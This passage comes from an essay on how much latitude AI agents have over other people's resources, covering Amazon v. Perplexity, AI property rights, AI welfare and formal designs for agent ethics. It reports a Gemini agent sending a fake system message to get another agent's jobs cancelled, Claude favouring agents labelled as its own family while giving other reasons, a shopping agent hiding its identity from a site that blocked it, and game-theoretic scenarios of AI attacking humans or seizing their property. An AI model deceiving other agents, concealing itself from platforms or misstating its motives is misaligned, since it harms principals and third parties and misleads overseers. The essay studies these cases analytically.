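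Taking the square root of the product fixes this for two people. Bargaining then scores 35 and the stored rule about 24.5, so bargaining is worth choosing only if the effort it takes lowers its score by less than about 10.5. Levine and colleagues present their formula as one of several possible versions, and the idea of matching effort to the decision doesn't depend on it.

A more basic problem is that the result depends on what happens if Ana and Ben don't reach an agreement. The calculation above assumes that Ben would keep his hours. If Ana's agent were free to take them, she would start with a gain of 100 and Ben with a loss of 30. He would pay at most 30 to get the hours back and she would want at least 100, so an imagined bargain would leave the hours with Ana and give Ben nothing. The agent therefore has to know whose hours they are before it can simulate a negotiation over them.

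## Whose resources and whose welfare count

The compute cases include only Ana and Ben, and adding another party can change the answer on either account. Suppose Ben's job in case 2 updates a timetable for 40 commuters, each of whom loses 2 if it is late. The sum is then 100 − 30 − 40 × 2 = −10 instead of 70, so on the net-welfare account Ana's agent should not take the hours. Now suppose instead that the ten hours belong to Ben's employer, who lets him use them for work. Ana's agent could then take two of them with the employer's consent even if Ben objected, and Ben's own consent might not count.

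Both accounts therefore need a list of parties, either those who can own things or those who can gain and lose. The simplest list contains people and organisations but no software.

### What an agent can get from its principal

If only people and organisations count, Ana's agent has no hours or welfare of its own. When it runs a job on Ana's hours, it is using her liberty to do so. She cannot give it a liberty to use Ben's hours, because she has none herself. If Ben lends her two hours, the agent may use those too, unless his terms rule that out. If an emergency would justify Ana in using Ben's disk space, it would also justify her agent in using it for her, with the same duty to tell him and pay for any loss.

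An agent can therefore have no more latitude over third parties than its principal has the authority to give it, though she may give it less. The same limit applies when an agent delegates to another agent. Suppose Ana's company lets her spend 50 on extra computing time, and she tells her agent to spend up to 80. The agent may still spend only 50. If it spends 20 and passes the rest of the task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent may spend at most 30, even if its instructions allow more.

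The net-welfare account leads to a similar limit. If Ana shouldn't take Ben's hours because he would lose more than she would gain, sending software to take them doesn't reduce the net loss. It can increase the loss, because software may do far more of something than a person would. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that online platforms told them an agent answering one user's query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person.

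Suppose 10,000 people visit a website each day and load 15 pages each, for a total of 150,000 pages. If 1,000 of them instead send agents that load 300 pages each, the site has to serve 435,000 pages, nearly three times as many. Each agent has loaded only pages that its principal was free to load. So a rule that an agent may do whatever its principal may do has to limit the amount of activity as well as the kind.

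### Three principles for websites

It is also unclear when permission to do something includes permission to send an agent to do it. Ben might lend Ana his disk on the understanding that only she will use it. Websites raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because a user's agent acts through her account but uses the site owner's machines.

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles:

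- *Delegation*: someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent that she has authorized.
- *Transparency*: agents should identify themselves and their principals, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- *Proportional restriction*: platforms should restrict agents only to address concrete risks, and by the least restrictive means that works.

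Supporters of the delegation principle compare an agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. Blocking the surrogate prevents the patient from exercising his own authority. They also compare an agent to a browser. A site shouldn't admit only people who use one particular browser, and they think it also shouldn't exclude people who prefer to use an agent.

A site owner could reply that a newspaper may forbid a subscriber to share her password with a friend, so it may also forbid her to share it with an agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. That is true of the agent, but the company that runs it may profit from the visit. They address one such case when they say that an agent that gathers training data for its developer while shopping for its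 user goes beyond what the user delegated. They say less about a developer that earns money as an intermediary between the site and its customers.

The transparency principle creates a difficulty on sites that people may visit anonymously. Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove that somebody has authorized it without revealing who.

For the third principle, they borrow a test from constitutional law. A restriction must serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and not do more harm than good. Suppose the website above can serve 400,000 pages a day, so 435,000 would overload it. A ban on agents would prevent the overload. But the 9,000 people who visit in person load 135,000 pages, which leaves 265,000 for the 1,000 agents. A daily limit of 265 pages per agent would also prevent the overload, so the ban fails the second part of the test.

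Pattison and colleagues accept fraud, infrastructure costs and the privacy of third parties as legitimate grounds for restrictions. They also allow some sites, such as support groups, to stay mainly human. In March 2026, volunteers banned an AI agent that had been writing and editing Wikipedia articles, which was consistent with these principles. Protecting a platform from competition would not be a legitimate ground, and protecting its advertising revenue probably wouldn't be either.

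### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. The assistant did not send the text that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it.

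In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of intruding covertly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued the following month, and in its complaint called this a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had called Amazon's earlier legal threat "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

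A district court first sided with Amazon. In March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The court thought Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because Amazon hadn't given permission, even though the customers had.

The Ninth Circuit court of appeals suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith's opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's servers. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity, so its acts should count as Perplexity's.

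The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon with the assistant as her tool. The statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the court read "whoever" to mean persons, which the assistant is not. It added that on Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might face criminal liability for helping Perplexity access Amazon. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For instance, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price, but customers would have chosen to use the assistant anyway.

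This decision fits the view of agents as delegates, because it attributes the agent's visit to the customer. But it doesn't establish that Amazon must admit her agent. The court did not consider tort claims, and it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If the customer is the one visiting, the terms she accepted may matter more.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying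 that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

The case was still going on in December. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

### Who argues from a domain and who from welfare

Amazon argues mainly that it is entitled to decide whether shopping agents can use its store. It told the press that agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared them to delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. A restaurant can decline to be listed without proving that the app would harm it. Amazon has also alleged that agents create security risks and worsen the shopping experience, but its claim to exclude them doesn't depend on those harms.

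Perplexity argues that the choice of which software to shop with should be the user's. Pattison and colleagues make a similar claim in their delegation principle, but most of their case for changing the law is about welfare. They expect agents to save people time, help them compare prices and challenge unfair charges, and provide help that only wealthy people can now afford.

Pattison and colleagues' principle of proportional restriction would take away much of a site owner's control over its site. Amazon could restrict agents' access only by showing that each restriction prevents enough harm. Pattison and colleagues recognise that American law imposes no general duty to help a competitor, and want new rules. They argue that platforms often present themselves as neutral forums, for example to avoid liability for what users do there, and so shouldn't control how people reach the content. That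 argument is stronger for a marketplace open to many sellers than for a shop selling its own goods.

Transparency without a limit on blocking would favour site owners, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude. Amazon has said it would exclude Perplexity's agent. The present rules therefore predictably lead agents to hide, although hiding makes an honest agent look like a malicious bot. Pattison and colleagues' first two principles depend on the third in practice, because an honest agent gains little by identifying itself to a site that may reject it for any reason.

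The user's claim is strongest over what happens on her own computer. She may use an ad blocker, and Pattison and colleagues think an agent that ignores advertisements is no different. If they are right, the site's lost revenue is a setback but not an interference, like the older bakery's lost business. But if the site's owner may admit people on condition that they come in person, the agent's visit is itself an interference, even if the site loses nothing.

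The net-welfare account counts a site's lost revenue and also the effects on people who never use agents. Suppose 1,000 readers of a news site each gain 3 a month by sending agents, and the site loses 2,000 a month in advertising. The total is 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000. But suppose the site makes up the loss by closing a section that cost 2,000 a month to produce and was worth 1 a month to each of 5,000 other readers. The site then breaks even, but the total is 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000. A calculation that included only the site and the people using agents would show a gain of 3,000.

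### Property and contracts for AI systems

So far, software has not owned anything. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein want to extend them to AI systems because they think this would make people safer from systems whose goals differ from ours.

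They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below, with the humans' result listed first, are invented to show the structure.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 4 by attacking it and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if neither had attacked.

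Trade can remove the incentive to attack a peaceful partner. Suppose the two sides could make 20 exchanges, each worth 0.5 to both sides, as long as they stay at peace. Peace is then worth 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13 to each, while a successful surprise attack still yields 4.

Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Suppose one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *q*. It can expect 13*q* from keeping the peace and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* from attacking, so keeping the peace is better if *q* is above 0.1. Without trade, no value of *q* would be high enough.

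Salib and Goldstein emphasize property and contracts because an AI system gains nothing by earning money if anyone may take it, or by doing work if the customer needn't pay. They think a right against needless harm, like those the law gives some animals, would do little to prevent conflict, because it wouldn't create gains from trade. The AI system would also need some immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, because it would have less reason to expect future trade if people could cancel its property rights whenever that suited them.

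One argument for giving AI systems domains is based on welfare. Like other indirect accounts, it supports rights because of their expected results, mainly for human beings. The AI systems need not be conscious, but they need goals that they can pursue with money or other resources. If the rights made people less safe, the argument would no longer support them.

A serious objection is that powerful AI systems could maintain a property system among themselves that excluded humans. European colonists often enforced property rights against one another while taking land from the people who already lived there. Trade with humans might also become less important to AI systems as they learned to do more for themselves.

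Suppose AI systems gain 100 from trading with one another and 10 from trading with humans, and could seize human property worth 45 after the costs of fighting. If seizing it ended their trade with humans but did not affect trade among themselves, they would come out ahead by 45 − 10 = 35, so respecting their property would not protect ours.

A defender can reply that the seizure would also set a precedent, and weaker AI systems might fear that stronger ones would take their property next. If there were a 40 per cent chance that this fear would destroy the AI systems' trade with one another, the seizure would cost them another 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, and they would lose 5 overall. That reply works only if AI systems think the same rules protect human property and their own. They might easily treat the two differently, as the colonists did. So property rights for AI systems may reduce the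 risk of conflict while trade with us is valuable to them, but these rights can't by themselves keep that trade valuable.

Such rights would also mean that an agent's resources no longer all belonged to its principal. If Ana's agent owned two hours on the cluster, Ana would need its consent to use them. She would have to negotiate with it, and it would have its own interests and might prefer to sell the hours to Ben.

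### Whether AI systems have welfare

On the net-welfare account, an AI system counts only if things can go well or badly for it, so owning resources isn't enough. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish theories on which welfare consists of good and bad experiences from those on which it consists of satisfied and frustrated preferences. A system that had preferences but felt nothing could have welfare only on the second kind of theory.

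Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could have welfare. Robert Long and others see a realistic possibility that systems in the near future will be conscious or have the kind of agency that matters morally, while Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Cassel and colleagues, who cite both views, think no clear evidence settles the matter.

Whether to shut down an AI assistant can depend on how likely it is to have welfare. Suppose the operator can give Ana a benefit of 10 by permanently shutting down an assistant that no person needs any more. If the assistant has welfare, the shutdown reduces that welfare by 50. If the probability that it has welfare is *p*, the expected net gain is 10 − 50*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.2. Two operators who agreed about everything else would choose differently if one put *p* at 0.1 and the other at 0.3.

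Copies make the sum harder. If there were 20 such assistants and each had a 10 per cent chance of having welfare, the expected result of shutting them all down would be 10 − 20 × 0.1 × 50 = −90. Someone could protect an almost useless project by assigning more copies to it. Guaranteed domains have a similar problem if every agent gets an equal share. If Ana runs one agent on the cluster and Ben runs nine, she gets two of the twenty hours and he gets eighteen. This is a good practical reason to assign shares to principals, at least until we have some way to tell which systems count separately.

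Adding AI systems to the list can also mean that a change is no longer a Pareto improvement. In case 1, Ben has no use for two of his hours. But if his agent wants to spend them checking its own work, and its preferences count, then Ben's agent is worse off when Ana's agent takes them.

### How AI models treat one another

Models already behave as though other models can gain and lose. Cassel and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic or its fellowship programme, define *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others who may have welfare, for their own sake. The behaviour they measured is consistent with this disposition but doesn't prove it, because a model might help another out of habit or to achieve some further goal. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings with a second agent.

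In one setting that closely resembles the compute cases, an agent has queued just enough jobs on a shared cluster to finish before a deadline. A second agent arrives and can't make progress unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. Grok gave up places in the queue most often, followed by GPT, and the highest and lowest rates among the models were 17 percentage points apart. When the first agent refused, the second occasionally tried to deceive it. One Gemini agent sent a fake system message that the simulation had ended, along with a command that would have cancelled the other agent's jobs.

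In other settings, models could comfort a subagent after an abusive code review, help a struggling peer with a proof, or protect the subjects of an experiment on AI models. Averaged over all seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard for welfare 38 per cent of the time and the other models between 27 and 32 per cent. The models' behaviour differed much more than these averages suggest. Claude comforted others more readily than it gave them resources, while GPT did the opposite.

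Claude also treated some models as though they mattered more than others. When Cassel and colleagues asked it to design experiments on 66 open-source models, it raised more concerns about larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. It once reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Showing more concern for larger models might be a sensible use of weak evidence, if they are more likely to have welfare. But Claude also protected subjects more often when the user described the experiment as research on AI welfare, and that description has no bearing on whether the subjects can be harmed.

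Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less. On average across the settings, a model's rates for its own family and for others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, though one of those results did not replicate.

The researchers then varied an agent's label independently of its underlying model. When agents shared a budget for resources, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51 per cent of sessions, but to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 per cent. Only the label had a robust effect. Claude rarely mentioned it in its explanations. It usually said it was maximizing efficiency when it helped an agent labelled Claude, and focusing on its own task when it refused another.

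Neither account of latitude supports this. If the queue places belong to Ana, her agent may not give them away unless she has delegated that choice. On the net-welfare account, it might be right to give them up for a more valuable job, but a label doesn't make Ben's job more valuable. Cassel and colleagues point out that people may be the ones who lose, since a lender's agent that favoured agents from its own family would treat customers differently depending on which company's agent they used.

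The study doesn't show whether concern for welfare caused any of this behaviour, and it mostly tested agents in pairs. It also assumes treatment that is good for people would be good for AI models. The favouritism matters even if models have no welfare, because it affects who gets the resources. If Ana's agent runs on Claude and Ben's runs on GPT, Ben may get more of Ana's computing time by relabelling his agent.

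## Building either account into artificial agents

To make agents follow either account of latitude instead of favouring their own model family, a designer needs a rule precise enough for software to apply. Researchers have proposed rules that protect domains, rules that add up welfare, and several that do some of both. Most tests of these rules have used small artificial environments.

### Boundaries between systems

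*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) recounts that the researcher Andrew Critch uses "boundary" for anything that approximately separates one region from another causally, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a firewall. Critch wants a definition that doesn't mention preferences, because outsiders can observe a flow of information more easily than what somebody wants.

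He divides the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- V, the inside of the system,
- A, the active part of its boundary, through which it affects the outside,
- P, the passive part, through which the outside affects it, and
- E, the environment.

For Ben's agent, V might be the state of its job, P its inbox, A its outgoing messages, and E everything else, including Ana's agent. A and P together form a *Markov blanket* if someone who knows V, A and P can predict the system's next state as well as someone who also knows E. The blanket is "directed" because influence comes in through P and goes out through A.

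Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. He calls the inward leak "infiltration":

Infil = Agg over *t* of I( (V, A) at *t* + 1 ; E at *t* | (V, A, P) at *t* )

Here I is *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing E adds to a prediction of the next V and A for someone who already knows V, A and P. Agg combines the results for all moments, for example by taking their average or maximum. A matching formula for "exfiltration" measures how much knowing V adds to a prediction of the next P and E for someone who already knows A, P and E.

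Suppose Ana's agent tosses a fair coin and writes the result directly into the memory of Ben's job. Someone who knew V, A and P could not predict the contents of that memory without also knowing the result of the toss, so the infiltration is 1 bit. If her agent instead sends the result to Ben's inbox and his agent stores it, the infiltration is zero, because P already contains the result. If her agent writes directly to the memory at one fixed step in every thousand, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step, but the maximum is still 1 bit.

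Critch also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep the system going. This requirement lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens its membrane through its own decision-making, so neither violates the other's boundary. Opening a membrane is like Ben using his power to waive his claim.

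But the formula measures prediction, and an intrusion can be perfectly predictable. If Ana's agent takes two of Ben's hours every midnight, knowing the environment doesn't improve a forecast of his job, so the infiltration is zero. A better measure would estimate how his job would have gone if her agent had acted differently. That requires a causal model as well as a record of what usually happens.

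The measure can also miss deception, because a false message arrives through the inbox like a true one. A lie that makes Ben's agent shut itself down for good would violate Critch's requirement about decisions, but one that wastes only two hours of Ben's time might not.

### A minimal morality for AI

The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wants to use boundaries in a safety specification for powerful AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online dialogue, he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, and perhaps against excluding people from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries wouldn't cover everything, and clean air and water, for instance, would probably need their own rules.

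He hopes there is a list of features, understandable to people, such that keeping them all near zero would make humanity's survival very likely. Boundary violations would make up much of the list. This requires less of an AI system than learning everything people value. For example, according to an explanation of the plan quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary.

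Surgery is an awkward case for such a rule. Dalrymple points out that a patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon. He thinks the solution is a theory of "boundary protocols", procedures by which people can open their boundaries, but says he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics. A protocol would have to treat a patient's earlier consent as still valid while she is unconscious during the operation. It would also have to cover patients who arrive unconscious and have never been asked.

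The opposite problem is that people can be destroyed without anything crossing their boundaries. A commenter in the compilation imagines AI systems that run the whole economy until people forget how to run it themselves. The systems then stop maintaining it, and everyone dies.

One reply is that an AI system that promises support and then withdraws it has stolen something, because people made plans that relied on the promise. That is a good answer when there was a promise, but people can come to depend on a system that never promised them anything. The reply also relies on a claim created by agreement, which measuring information flow wouldn't reveal. The same participant considers telling AI systems to minimize boundary violations overall, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism. This instruction would also allow a system to violate one person's boundary to prevent five other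 violations, which Nozick's side constraints forbid.

Property raises a more ordinary difficulty. In case 1, the only difference between Ben's two idle hours and hours the operator never assigned is an entry in the scheduler's records. A comment on Dalrymple's dialogue makes the general point that the boundaries of property and of communities depend on local law and custom. A designer could count the scheduler's entry as part of Ben's boundary, but she would then be using his rights to find the boundary, so she couldn't also use it to work out what his rights are.

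### Interfering with a plan

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) propose protecting people's plans instead. They argue that people act for reasons, so every action belongs to an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They write person *a*'s plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), where C stands for the reasons and A for the action.

Ana's plan C₁ ⇒ A₁ interferes with Ben's plan C₂ ⇒ A₂ when

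- it is physically possible for C₁ and C₂ to hold together, and
- A₁ interferes with A₂.

Ana violates Ben's autonomy if she can't rationally deny that her plan interferes with his.

Whether an action interferes with a plan depends on the plan's conditions. Suppose you plan to cross the street to catch a bus as soon as no cars are coming. If I pull you back when the road is clear, I interfere with your plan. If a car is coming and you can't hear my warning, I may pull you out of its way, because your plan never included stepping in front of it. Consent can add a condition to a plan. If Ben agrees that Ana may use his hours whenever the queue is short, his own plan for those hours becomes "if the queue is not short, run my job".

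Hooker and Kim prefer a principle like this to a numerical weight for autonomy. They criticise a system by Anderson and Anderson that scored respect for a patient's autonomy at +2 and a violation at −2, alongside scores for benefit. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison, the violation would have to score about −10,001 to prevent it, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. It is hard to see why the manager's autonomy should be worth more because more people would gain from violating it.

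They also extend the principle to groups. Suppose five users between them plan to use all fifty hours in a pool, and Ana's agent takes two of those hours at random. It can't tell whose plan will fail, but it must believe that not all five can succeed. It therefore violates the users' joint autonomy.

The principle forbids the taking in case 2, because Ben plans to use all ten hours, but permits it in case 1 if he has no plan for the other two hours. It would also permit Ripstein's nap, unless you planned to be in bed that afternoon. So the principle protects what people are doing with their things, which is less than a full domain of discretion.

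Another of Hooker and Kim's principles might fill this gap. It requires that Ana be able to believe her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. If every agent took idle hours, users might lock those hours, leaving none to take. But this objection applies only if users would respond that way.

In Case 3, whether Ana interferes with Ben's plan can depend on how the plan is described. If it is "if I am two hours short, buy two", her purchase seems to block it. If it is "if I am two hours short and two are still for sale, buy them", her purchase only prevents its condition from being met. Hooker and Kim don't analyse interference further because they consider the idea clear enough in practice. It isn't clear enough when agents compete, since whether Ana interferes seems to depend on whether Ben had a claim to the hours.

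### Rewarding an agent for other people's gains

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A simple way to build in concern for welfare is to change the reward. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith proposed agents that count other parties' expected future returns as well as their own reward. With one other party, the idea is roughly

total = own reward + w × other party's expected future return,

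where *w* is the weight on the other party.

Suppose Ana's agent can save her 12 by deleting a shared index. Ben uses the index every night and gains 2 each time. If a gain tomorrow counts for nine-tenths of a gain today, his future return from the index is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. An agent that considers only Ana will delete the index. An agent that gives Ben's return a weight of 1 compares 12 with 20 and leaves the index alone. If the probability that Ben still uses it is *p*, the agent should leave it alone when 20*p* is more than 12, which means *p* is above 0.6.

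This is a sensible way to avoid careless damage. It is less suitable as a rule about who may use what, because the weight affects Ana's hours as well as Ben's. With a weight of 1, the agent takes Ben's hours in case 2, and with a weight of 4 it doesn't. But suppose Ana's job needs two of her own hours and is worth 20. With a weight of 4, her agent would give those hours to Ben whenever he could gain more than 5 from them, although she never authorized it to give anything away.

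Lowering the weight protects Ana's hours but exposes Ben's, and raising it does the reverse. No single weight can represent the idea that each of them decides about their own hours.

### Measuring cooperation between delegates

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) consider how well a whole group of principals does when each delegates its decisions to an agent. They distinguish problems of *control*, where an agent does not do what its own principal wants, from problems of *cooperation*, where the agents do not work well together.

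In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car alone and nothing to either if both take it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and their average is 3. If one took the beach road, the average would be (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.

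Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *individual alignment*, how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's,
- *individual capability*, how well it pursues its own preferences,
- *collective alignment*, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and
- *collective capability*, how much of the welfare lost through selfish choices they manage to recover.

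Individual alignment is 1 − ½ × the distance between the two sets of preferences, once both are on a standard scale. For collective capability, two fully capable cars score 0 if both take the motorway and 1 if they achieve the average of 4.

They then prove a limit on how far the principals can fall short of the best possible average. In outline,

shortfall ≤ M + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

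M grows as agents become less aligned with their principals. The worst stable result is w₀ for fully capable agents and wₑ for agents as capable as these. The best possible average for the agents is w*, CC is their collective capability, and *r* converts their units into the principals'. R is what remains if no single conversion rate fits everyone.

That last term can matter even when nothing else goes wrong. In case 2, suppose Ben's agent has exactly his preferences but represents them on a scale four times as large. The agent still counts as perfectly aligned once the scales are standardised, because multiplying by four doesn't change what anyone prefers. But when the agents add their own numbers, they get 100 − 120 = −20 and leave the hours with Ben, so Ana and Ben together miss a gain of 100 − 30 = 70. The result is still *Pareto-optimal*, because no change would have benefited both of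 them, and that is all that perfect alignment and capability guarantee unless the scales match.

Someone who believes in guaranteed domains would object even if the scales matched. The agents would then achieve the highest average only if Ana got the hours, so Ben's refusal would count as a shortfall of 35 per principal.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on small, randomly generated games. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations. The tests date from 2024 and did not involve agents working on shared systems, so they mainly show how the measures behave.

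### Preserving agency

A third approach protects what people are able to do, without assuming that they own it or have plans for it. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI system can do everything people ask and still leave them with less control over their future. A system that recommends actions may gradually narrow the choices its user considers and change what she wants. She will then approve of the result, so her approval is poor evidence that she has lost no control.

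They conclude that designers should treat the preservation of agency as a separate goal and penalize its loss. A simple version would be

score = benefit − λ × loss of agency,

where λ is the size of the penalty. In Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, AI systems drastically changed simulated people's goals even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These 2023 simulations were simple, but they make it plausible that small, repeated effects are worth measuring.

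If agency includes having options, this design can detect a loss in case 1, because Ben could have changed his mind and used his idle hours. But it detects a similar loss in case 3, where Ana's purchase takes away his option to buy, so it doesn't distinguish interference from fair competition.

It can also protect people from their own decisions. Suppose Ben wants to hand all his scheduling to an assistant for a year, and doing so would make him better off by 40. The assistant estimates his loss of agency at 10, and λ is 5. The score is 40 − 5 × 10 = −10, so the assistant refuses. Mitelut and colleagues think agency shouldn't depend on what people intend at present, and that AI systems must increasingly evaluate it for them. That would make agency something like an inalienable entitlement. Hart would say that Ben has lost control of the agency the rule was supposed to protect.

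### A minimum that nobody may take away

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets a minimum instead of a penalty. It uses the *capability approach* of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. For example, someone may own a book but not know how to read it.

In London and Heidari's account, everyone is entitled to the basic capabilities a person needs to form and pursue a life plan. Everyone is also entitled to pursue any reasonable plan that doesn't restrict other people's basic entitlements.

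To make the first precise, they list the ways of living open to a person *i*, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. Her *real freedom*, Qᵢ*, consists of those ways of living that reach a minimum level in every basic capability. If Qᵢ*′ is her real freedom after an interaction, the interaction is permissible only if

Qᵢ*′ ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one adequate way of living is still open to her.

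Suppose there are two basic capabilities, health and companionship, and the minimum for each is 5. Three ways of living are open to Ben, scoring (7, 6), (6, 5) and (8, 3) on health and companionship respectively. Only the first two are adequate. An interaction that removes just the first satisfies the condition, but one that removes both adequate options breaks it. Ben could still live the third way, but his excellent health wouldn't make up for too little companionship. The design therefore prevents some trades that a sum of welfare allows.

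It also handles the case of the AI systems that stop maintaining the economy well. Withdrawing support changes people's resources, so it counts as an interaction, and it is impermissible if it leaves them without an adequate way to live. This holds even if nothing crossed a boundary and no one made a promise.

The first condition is usually too weak to protect computing time. Losing two hours is unlikely to leave Ben without an adequate life, so the condition doesn't rule out case 1 or case 2. London and Heidari say the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and their second entitlement may also protect him. The condition can also put all the responsibility on whoever acts last. If two agents each remove one of Ben's two adequate ways of living, only the second agent breaks the condition, even if both did the same amount of damage.

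London and Heidari don't currently intend designers to automate these tests, for instance by having an agent rate Ben's companionship before deciding whether to use his disk. They offer the mathematics as a common language for people who work on AI and people who work on ethics.

### Contracts and common policies

Agents can sometimes make an agreement instead of rating one another's lives. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) describes contract methods as adding binding commitments or transfers of reward to a game. Its examples include work by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023).

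In the earlier example, two agents both run at full speed, each gaining 10 for its own principal and reducing the other principal's result by 30, so each principal loses 20. If the agents sign a contract under which an agent that runs at full speed pays the other 15, running at full speed changes its own principal's result by 10 − 15 = −5, whatever the other agent does. Neither agent then runs at full speed, and both principals end up at zero instead of losing 20.

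A contract like this fits both accounts, because each party consents and total welfare rises. Ana's agent only needs to know that Ben's agent has accepted, not that full speed costs Ben 30. But somebody has to observe each agent's speed and collect the payments.

Contracts can also harm people who did not agree to them. If Ana's and Ben's agents agree to fill a shared disk with their backups, Ana and Ben might each gain 5 while Carla loses 40, so total welfare falls by 30. Requiring Carla's signature would prevent this, but a rule that everyone affected must sign would bring back the paralysis objection.

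Bharadwaj and colleagues' own method, from 2026, works without a contract. Each agent learns which action it would want *everyone* to choose. After each step, it observes its own reward and whether all the agents chose the same action. It updates its estimate of that action's value only if they did. In the example above, an agent would learn that full speed for all brings −20 and restraint for all brings zero, so it would choose restraint.

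The method is for *symmetric* games, in which the agents have the same choices and swapping their places swaps their payoffs. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in these games the agents' estimates converge to the same values. In a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents, their method sustained the fish stock and gave everyone equal catches, and it did better than the methods they compared it with. They suggest it for copies of one AI system, which often face one another in symmetric situations.

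The method can miss better outcomes, as the two cars show. If both must make the same choice, the motorway is better, and each gets 3. But each would get 3.2 on average if both independently took the motorway four times in five, and 4 on average if they took turns. The method also leaves an agent vulnerable to others that don't use it. An agent that had learned restraint would lose 30 for its principal whenever it met one that ran at full speed. And the method gives no guidance on case 2, where Ana and Ben differ in what they own and need.

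### What each design must know

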